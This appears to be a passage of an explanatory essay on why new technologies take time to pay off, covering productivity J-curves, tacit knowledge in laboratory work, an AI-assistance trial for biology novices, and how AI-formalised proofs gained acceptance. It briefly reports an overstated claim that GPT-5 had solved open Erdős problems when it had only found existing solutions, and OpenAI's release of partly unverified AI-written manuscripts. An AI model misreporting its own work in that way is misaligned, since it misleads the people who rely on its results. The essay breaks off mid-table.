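Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises above its starting point, so the curve is J-shaped. The fall is misleading because the company does not become less productive in the first two years, and the later gain is overstated because 3 of the 5 extra units a year from the third year onward are only the normal return on the earlier effort. The company needs four years of higher output to recover the 20 units of goods it gave up.

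Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing investment from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings, equipment and other recorded assets, some of the difference may be the value of know-how that accompanies its computers. After adjusting for this, they estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent above the official level. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the correction could be too large.

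Researchers have since looked for the curve in companies that use AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI had productivity about 1.3 percentage points lower in the short run, and older companies lost the most. Among companies that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, but the companies that AI hurt most may have closed.

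The researchers also tried to correct for existing differences between adopters and other companies, and the estimated loss rose to around 60 percentage points. It is hard to believe that the typical loss is that large, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. The data predate ChatGPT and cover uses such as machine vision on production lines.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms and found that AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent, with no sign of an initial loss. The gains were larger where firms also spent more on training and software, which fits the idea that know-how matters. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported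 no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three.

These results do not settle whether AI follows a J-curve. The theory predicts a flat or negative effect in the early years, but a disappointing technology would produce the same effect, and only data from later years can distinguish the two. Electrification had still made little difference to the manufacturing totals more than 35 years after the first power stations. If AI mainly replaces steps in existing office work, companies may soon see small gains, like the savings on coal, but wait longer for the larger gains that depend on reorganisation. That wait is part of the shared stages, since a company has to reorganise whether or not anyone understands how the model reached its results.

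### Adoption lags between countries

The factory electrification example covers one technology in one country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet. On average, countries adopted these technologies 45 years after their invention.

Few countries recorded when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its later growth curve. In their model, use climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens as further improvements matter less, so the bend in the curve indicates how long ago it arrived. A country that adopted the technology at the same time but uses less of it has a lower curve with the same bend. The method allows comparisons across many countries, but the dates depend on the model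 being right.

The lags have become shorter. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries about four years faster, and Comin and Hobijn concluded that this acceleration began long before digital technology. Part of the decline may arise because their data end in 2003. They dated the internet to 1983, so its measured lag could not exceed 20 years in any country, while the lag for steamships could be as long as two centuries.

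A lag measured to a technology's arrival also ends early, because a country counts as an adopter when it begins to use the technology. American factories had begun to use electric motors by 1883 or 1884. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap between rich and poor countries in when technologies arrive has narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how much they use them after arrival has widened.

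## Tacit knowledge: what written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but cannot fully write down. They usually pass it on through practice and contact. The Detroit Edison Company, for example, sent factories its engineers instead of a manual. There are few dated records of the delay this causes, but it may account for some of the eight-year difference in lag between inventors who use their own research and those who use other people's.

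### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually cannot explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, counted this as knowledge because the cyclist reliably stays upright.

Polanyi explained tacit knowledge by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A skilled person attends to the result while relying on many small movements, and concentrating on the movements spoils the performance. A batsman, for example, attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses. Motion studies, which break a skill into its parts, can therefore help in training but cannot replace practice, because the learner still has to work out how to combine the parts.

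Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. In one experiment, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The volunteers soon began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but they picked the wrong ones when asked to identify them.

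These examples show that people can know something before they can state it, but not that nobody could ever state it. Polanyi accepted that a motion study might reveal how a cyclist balances. The reason the knowledge is still unwritten matters to anyone trying to shorten a lag.

### What could be written down and what needs practice

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it tacit. People could describe relational knowledge but have not, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or do not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the habits that let a cyclist ride safely in traffic.

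Each kind of tacit knowledge causes a different delay. Relational knowledge delays people only until somebody notices what is missing and supplies it. Somatic knowledge takes practice, even if scientists can describe exactly what the body is doing. People pick up collective knowledge by spending time among those who have it. Collins wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he could not foresee anyone making it explicit.

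Most skills combine all three. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He also pointed out that the three feel the same to someone who lacks them. A physicist whose apparatus does not work cannot tell whether she is missing a fact or needs more practice.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

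Collins's first evidence, in *The TEA Set* (1974), came from the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when other teams had not got past about half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Most British physicists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

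By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each one for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations. He interviewed staff at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded.

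Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Collins mapped 12 such transfers, and in 4 of them somebody had moved to another laboratory for a longer period. Two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

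Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A scientist at Origin said that an article should prove you had done something without enabling others to do it. Laboratories that competed for grants and prestige answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered little.

Other gaps existed because the builders themselves did not know what mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that most people thought unimportant, and a scientist from Origin spotted this only because of his experience. A British group that was late to enter the field built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up without finding out why.

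Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to cut them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, the only such estimate he gives.

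The study covers one device in a new field, where scientists had not yet learned the relevant skills in their training. Collins admitted that this made it unusually good for illustrating his argument. The effects of secrecy and tacit knowledge are also hard to separate, since both leave the reader of a paper without what she needs. And a laboratory could reinvent the laser without contact. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced design.

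More detailed papers helped only up to a point. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool, but an American team that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the measurements. After the call, the team decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

Personal contact also takes up the expert's time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference visits had stopped his development work for a year.

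### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's other case shows a longer delay. The quality factor, or *Q*, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If an object vibrates *f* times a second, the size of its vibration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a time of

*Q* / (π × *f*)

From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire. Physicists elsewhere wanted to check this because they needed such a material for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. Groups at universities including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. A small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second would ring for 53 minutes at the Moscow value, compared with less than 7 minutes at 50 million.

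The experimenters hung the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and timed the decay. Energy escapes through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air as well as in the crystal, and these losses add up:

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(apparatus)

If the sapphire crystal's true quality factor is 400 million and the measured one is 50 million, the apparatus accounts for seven eighths of the lost energy. Mistakes therefore nearly always make the sapphire look worse than it is, so a team with poor technique can easily blame the crystal.

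*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how the Glasgow team learned to measure the Q of sapphire. In the summer of 1998 they spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins called Chekhov then worked in Glasgow for a week, but they still could not get a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it. Their best result was about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said.

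The team carried on because they had watched Chekhov work and trusted him. He returned in the summer of 1999 and worked 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. In mid-June they measured a *Q* of over 100 million, and a member of the team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Chekhov used a very short length of fine silk thread where the Glasgow team had used steel piano wire. He accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping that each run needed. He greased the thread with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose, and the Glasgow team discovered that some people's skin was too dry for this. They said the main thing they learned was patience. They would once have accepted a figure that stayed the same for a morning, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny changes for days.

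A 1985 book by Braginsky and his colleagues had already mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and a diagram showed a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram as a rough sketch, and nobody could write down exactly how much fat was enough.

Collins used the case to separate five reasons why knowledge may pass only through personal contact:

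| Type | Why a paper leaves it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | The vacuum used for trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not think to mention it, and the learner does not know to ask | The length of the thread |
| Ostensive | Someone can show it but cannot convey it in words or pictures | How much grease is enough |
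| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | The varnish on Stradivarius violins |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Forming sentences in their own language |

Harry Collins found no uncognizable knowledge in the exchange between Moscow and Glasgow, because both teams already shared the same scientific background. He was unsure whether to classify knowledge about the vacuum and the thread length as concealed knowledge or as mismatched salience.

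Collins held tacit knowledge only partly responsible for the 20-year delay. The Cold War also limited contact, some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, and the Moscow team had suggested that its crystals might be special. A better estimate of the delay tacit knowledge caused is the year or so from Glasgow's first visit to its first success, which included only three weeks of joint work. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian results.

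Collins suggested that papers should report how hard an experiment was. In his invented example, scientists write that their first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs of two hours each. A reader who failed 20 times would then know whether to keep going.

### Inventors who stay involved

Collins studied a handful of laboratories, but surveys of patents and licences suggest that the problem is common. In Jensen and Thursby's survey, university licensing staff said that 71 per cent of the inventions licensed between 1991 and 1995 could succeed commercially only if the inventor and the company cooperated on further development.

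That figure is a judgement by people who arrange licences, and the survey did not compare projects with and without the inventor. Projects may need inventors for ordinary development work as well as for their tacit knowledge.

The contracts fit the staff's view. A lump sum pays the inventor the same whether or not she helps afterwards, but a royalty gives her a share of sales and so a reason to keep working. About 84 per cent of the licences included royalties on sales, and royalties brought in 75 per cent of licence income. Companies may also prefer royalties because they spread the risk that the product fails.

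In *The Importance of Tacit Knowledge*, Maurseth and Svensson (2020) compared the profitability of commercializing patents with and without the inventor's active involvement, using data on patents owned by small firms and individual inventors. Profits were higher when the inventor was active, especially if another company had bought or licensed the patent. Even when the sale or licence came in a later phase of commercialization, the inventor's work in the first phase was what mattered. This suggests that inventors pass on their know-how early and can then leave.

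Cause and effect may run the other way, though, since inventors have more reason to stay with a patent that already looks profitable. The study also measured profit, not time, so it does not show how many years an inventor's absence adds. Licences are only a small part of the exchange between universities and companies. According to a chapter from the National Academies, industrial research managers rarely rank patents and licences among the most important ways of learning from academic research.

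### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

If AI systems could supply what written instructions leave out, beginners who used them should do better at the bench. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results.

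The main test was whether participants completed a whole sequence of biology tasks. About 5 per cent of the group with AI did, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

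The result fits Collins's account, because leading models had already beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. It also fits the simpler explanation that beginners did not know what to ask. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the better models released since.

### Knowledge that nobody has practised

Researchers who extract a new method from a model have no experienced practitioner to learn from. The British laser builders could visit a laboratory with a working laser, and the Glasgow team could invite Chekhov. Researchers working from a model are more like the people who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. Somebody has to develop the skill by trial and error, as Origin did.

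The Glasgow team persisted through a year of failures because they were sure that the Russians had succeeded. A team working from a model's internal workings would have nobody to tell them how hard the method was, so they would have to decide whether it was difficult or simply wrong. They might get some of the confidence that Glasgow got from watching Chekhov if the model's other predictions in the same field had proved right, but they still would not know whether they had interpreted the model correctly.

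The extra time depends on which skills the insight requires, and many insights will require only existing ones. If researchers learn from a model that molecules of a certain shape block a protein, chemists can make and test those molecules by their usual methods. If an insight requires a new technique, the direct route may require it too, because a person or a machine still has to carry out the model's proposal. In that case, the time spent learning the technique belongs to the shared stages, *s*.

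On the human route, people also need time to learn when an insight applies, as the medical student does at the bedside. This delay adds to *u*, the time for understanding and checking. A model can help by supplying many examples to practise on, as researchers did when they taught chess grandmasters concepts from a chess program.

### Coaches, recordings and robots

An AI coach could plausibly remove many relational gaps. It could ask a struggling physicist what her thread was made of and how long it was, even if she hadn't thought to mention either. But a coach trained on the laser papers of 1970 would probably have missed the transformer's importance, because hardly anyone knew that it mattered. Hong and colleagues tested the easier case of experienced biologists who had already mastered the techniques, and found no clear benefit.

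Video can preserve more than text. Polanyi told how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice but recognised him in a film of him walking. A camera in Moscow could have shown the Glasgow team the silk, the short thread and the days of small adjustments. The film would not have shown that some people's skin grease does not work, which the team learned only by trying. A method read out of a model cannot be filmed until somebody has learned to perform it.

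Manufacturers can also build the skill into a machine, though this helps later users much more than the first. Two Canadian companies began to make TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. The laboratory did not have to learn the skill, but the manufacturers had needed drawings and continuing advice from the laboratories that developed the lasers. The first commercial lasers went on sale some months after the summer of 1971, well over a year after the TEA laser was announced.

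Robots might shorten the first stage too, by running trials day and night. The Glasgow team tried 20 suspensions in three weeks, and a machine could probably have tried far more. But it would have varied only the factors its programmers or software had selected, which might not have included grease from behind an experimenter's ear. Even if a robot found the right settings, its owners might not know why they worked. Settings without an explanation are enough for the direct route but not for the human one.

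## How computer-assisted proofs gain acceptance among mathematicians

A new theorem needs no clinical trial, factory or regulator, so *s*, the time for the shared stages, is close to zero. Once a mathematician has written a proof, nearly all the delay before others accept it is spent checking and understanding it. Mathematics therefore makes it unusually easy to see how long people take to trust a result and whether they have to understand it first. The lag here ends when mathematicians accept the result, which may be decades before anyone uses it in a product.

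Referees used to be able to check a proof only by understanding it, which could take years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until 2006 to write out the details. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its million-dollar prize for the problem in 2010, but he refused it.

In a computer-assisted proof, a program carries out part of the argument, usually by working through more cases than any person could. Referees then have to decide whether to trust a calculation they cannot repeat by hand.

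### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a new proof in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that any four-colouring of a slightly smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole. The smallest five-colour map therefore cannot exist. The calculation took more than 1,000 hours.

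Other mathematicians could repeat the computer calculation in Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem on their own machines. The part that people had to check by hand was harder, with hundreds of pages of diagrams to show that the proof's list of map configurations was complete. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40 per cent of this part for his thesis and found an error. Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989, as a book of more than 700 pages.

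Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, gave up, and wrote their own. Their version, published in 1997, needs 633 arrangements instead of nearly 1,500, and 32 rules instead of more than 300 to show that the list of arrangements is complete, but it still needs a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a formal proof that a small program could check step by step.

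By then few mathematicians doubted the theorem. The lag from announcement to acceptance is one year if acceptance means publication in a journal, 21 years if it means a proof that other experts could check, and 29 years if it means the formal proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after six years of work with his student Samuel Ferguson. They had reduced the infinitely many packings to about 5,000 arrangements, and a computer solved around 100,000 optimisation problems to rule out any denser packing. The proof consisted of some 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

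The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, sent Hales's proof to 12 referees. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. An editor told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the main argument in 2005 anyway.

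In January 2003, Thomas Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture by computer. He expected it to take about 20 years of labour. His team completed the formal proof in August 2014, 16 years after he announced the original proof. They also corrected mistakes in the original text, none of them fatal.

### What critics objected to

Critics of these proofs complained that the program might contain a mistake, that no person can survey the whole argument, and that the proof does not explain why the theorem is true.

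Hales's referees worried mainly about mistakes. A formal proof removes most of this worry, because readers no longer have to trust a large collection of special-purpose programs. Gonthier, for example, wrote the four-colour calculation inside a proof checker and proved that his program was correct.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody could do that for Appel and Haken's proof, so he concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of an experiment with a machine, much as physicists believe a measurement. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and that an argument too long to survey can still be one.

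Many ordinary proofs would also fail Tymoczko's test. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said in Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* (2019) that mathematicians often accept long results because senior colleagues do. He believed that no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A formal proof is far longer than the original and so even harder to survey, but a sceptic needs to survey only the statement of the theorem and the checker, which are both short. That may not have satisfied Tymoczko, since the sceptic must still trust a machine to run the check.

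A formal proof does not by itself provide insight. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that mathematicians wanted to know why the theorem was true. Paul Halmos criticized the proof, comparing the computer to an oracle, and felt that people had learned almost nothing from it.

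Formalising a proof can produce insight, though. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he still had small doubts. Johan Commelin's team finished the check in 2022 with only minor corrections. Lean (2026), a presentation on the website of the proof checker they used, reports that the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the software as a guide. Scholze called the checker an assistant for finding a way through a thick jungle.

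### How a proof checker works

Lean is now the most widely used proof checker among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for showing that software has no bugs. It is also a programming language, and a formal proof in Lean is a file of code.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*, then

*a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*)

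A person sees at once that this proves the claim. A formal proof has to name *m* + *n* as the number that doubles to give the sum, and cite the rules of addition that allow the rearrangement. Each rule needs its own proof, going back to a few axioms.

Users of Lean don't write every step of a proof by hand. They write shorthand, which one large part of Lean translates into a minimal logical language. A small part called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. The kernel should reject an invalid proof even if the large part has a bug or an AI model wrote the proof, so users have to trust only the kernel.

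Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds definitions and theorems that anyone can build on. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, describes the burden of upkeep in the early years, when a theorem formalised in one version of Lean might fail in the next. The benefit, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), is that mathematicians who have never met can work on one proof, since none of them has to trust the others.

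### When the checker accepts the wrong thing

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. A small slip can make a hard problem easy. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose somebody formalises it as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than *N* that differ by at most 2". Then *p* and *q* can be the same prime, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof, more than 2,000 years ago, that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but the twin prime conjecture would remain open.

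The software can also have faults. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found one in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part was at an astronomically distant position, the logical definition gave an empty result but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how to turn that disagreement into a contradiction, which can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean team merged the first repair in about three hours and finished the rest in five days.

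The kernel was not at fault there. The trick works only if the user accepts compiled code as evidence, and Lean lists that as an extra axiom on request. But according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a kernel bug did briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in the summer of 2026. The main defence is to run the same proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

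### Automated formalisation

Until 2026, formal proof was too slow for routine use. Flyspeck took more than 11 years, formalizing Scholze's theorem took more than one year, and both projects needed teams of specialists.

AI also had a poor record on new theorems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had instead found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he did not know of those papers.

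Progress was rapid after that. A mathematician who ran a 2025 summer school on class field theory, a branch of number theory, recalls in a post on skybrian-links that formalising the subject's global case seemed like a fantasy at the time. On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of a counterexample to a claim by Erdős. The mathematician found some of the code horrible and some decent.

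Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995 after spending a year repairing a gap that reviewers had found. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help. On 4 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. An early attempt had stalled because the many copies of the model lost track of the project, and the team solved this with a shared record of which theorems depended on which.

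The 11 days do not include the earlier work on Mathlib and on files from Buzzard's project, both of which the model used. The model verified an existing proof that few people doubted, rather than finding a new one, but it did so at a speed that would have seemed absurd a year earlier.

In November the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code. Later results in the field should now be quicker to formalise, because mathematicians can build on the checked version.

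### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Institute's seven problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down, with the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that they can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

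The 88 hours do not include years of earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, five years before the proof. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, built a breakdown out of infinitely many smooth layers. By 2023 they had done this for a simpler set of equations, but only with an irregular outside force acting on the fluid. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

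Some mathematicians also dispute whether the result answers the original question, and Lean cannot settle this. The official problem comes in four versions. In two, the task is to prove that solutions stay smooth when no outside force acts, and in the other two, it is to prove that solutions can break down, with a smooth force allowed. OpenAI proved the two with a force. This meets the written conditions, but these mathematicians probably wanted to know what a fluid does on its own.

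The logic of the Navier-Stokes proof looks sound. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had checked the proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, with checkers they had built themselves. He thought the remaining distrust was mostly about ethics, since people accused AI companies of taking data and wasting water. Three days after the proof was announced, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, the BBC reported in early December that people had not yet verified the proof with as much confidence as a later one about prime numbers.

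A computer can verify a proof well before people can easily follow it, as happened with a related result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a Lean-verified proof for the simpler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. Scientific American reports that the pair began working through it step by step and rewriting it for other people. They were still doing this when news of their progress leaked, and on 7 September they released three papers, one of which Buckmaster described as "AI slop".

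### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

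Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half of the results had come out without full verification. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results were formalised. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the total, but they include only the faults that OpenAI found in one day, so the true error rate is unknown.

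Referees could not keep up with this many manuscripts. If one specialist spent a month on each, reviewing the whole set would take 60 years. Twelve referees spent four years on Hales's proof alone. The formalised results need much less work, but people still have to check that each formal statement matches the intended problem and explain the argument.

The way OpenAI's results were written made them harder to accept. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a favourite problem among the solved ones and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Researchers also found that others had already published some of the results.

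Other objections mainly concerned the effects on mathematics and mathematicians rather than correctness. Before the release, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed an open letter warning that the race between AI companies threatened the purpose of the subject. The Association for Human Mathematics urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Buckmaster told Business Insider that the release had wiped out the research programmes of many young mathematicians.

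Thurston saw something similar in the 1970s, without any AI. He proved so much so quickly about foliations, a way of slicing spaces into layers, that other researchers left the field. He blamed himself for producing theorems faster than he explained the ideas behind them, and later put more effort into teaching people his methods. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the new results, which may help in the same way.

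Some mathematicians were still impressed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one of the results, about the Riemann zeta function, would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

### The Riemann hypothesis

That result was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean.

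Volunteers confirmed the proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how they applied four tests that Buzzard had published the week before:

- The formal statement is the real problem. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and Alpöge had not written it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
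- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof does not exploit a fault in Lean. Several kernels accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

One independent kernel took 28 minutes to check the proof on a powerful computer. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, almost exactly what Hales's referees had said about his proof after four years of review. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement, but the communities had already done so.

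Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense. On 24 November he wrote that the code was "full of garbage" even though it compiled. Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who had found the right book in an infinite library and had not claimed to have written it. Calegari thought mathematicians could now begin the real work. The disagreement is another example of Thurston's point, because it was not about whether the theorem was true.

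Two other claims from the same day still need slower checks. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper arguing that a fluid can break down with no outside force, but as of late November they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that two researchers also published a conventional proof of the Riemann hypothesis after 12 years' work. The proof is 940 pages long, and referees will have to read it unless somebody formalises it.

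The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two more years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The earliest possible award is therefore near the end of 2028, two years after computers finished checking the proof.

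### Time to find, check and understand a proof

The table compares five proofs. The formal check counts from the announcement of the proof, or from its publication for Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Theorem | Time to find the proof | Time to a formal check | Human understanding |
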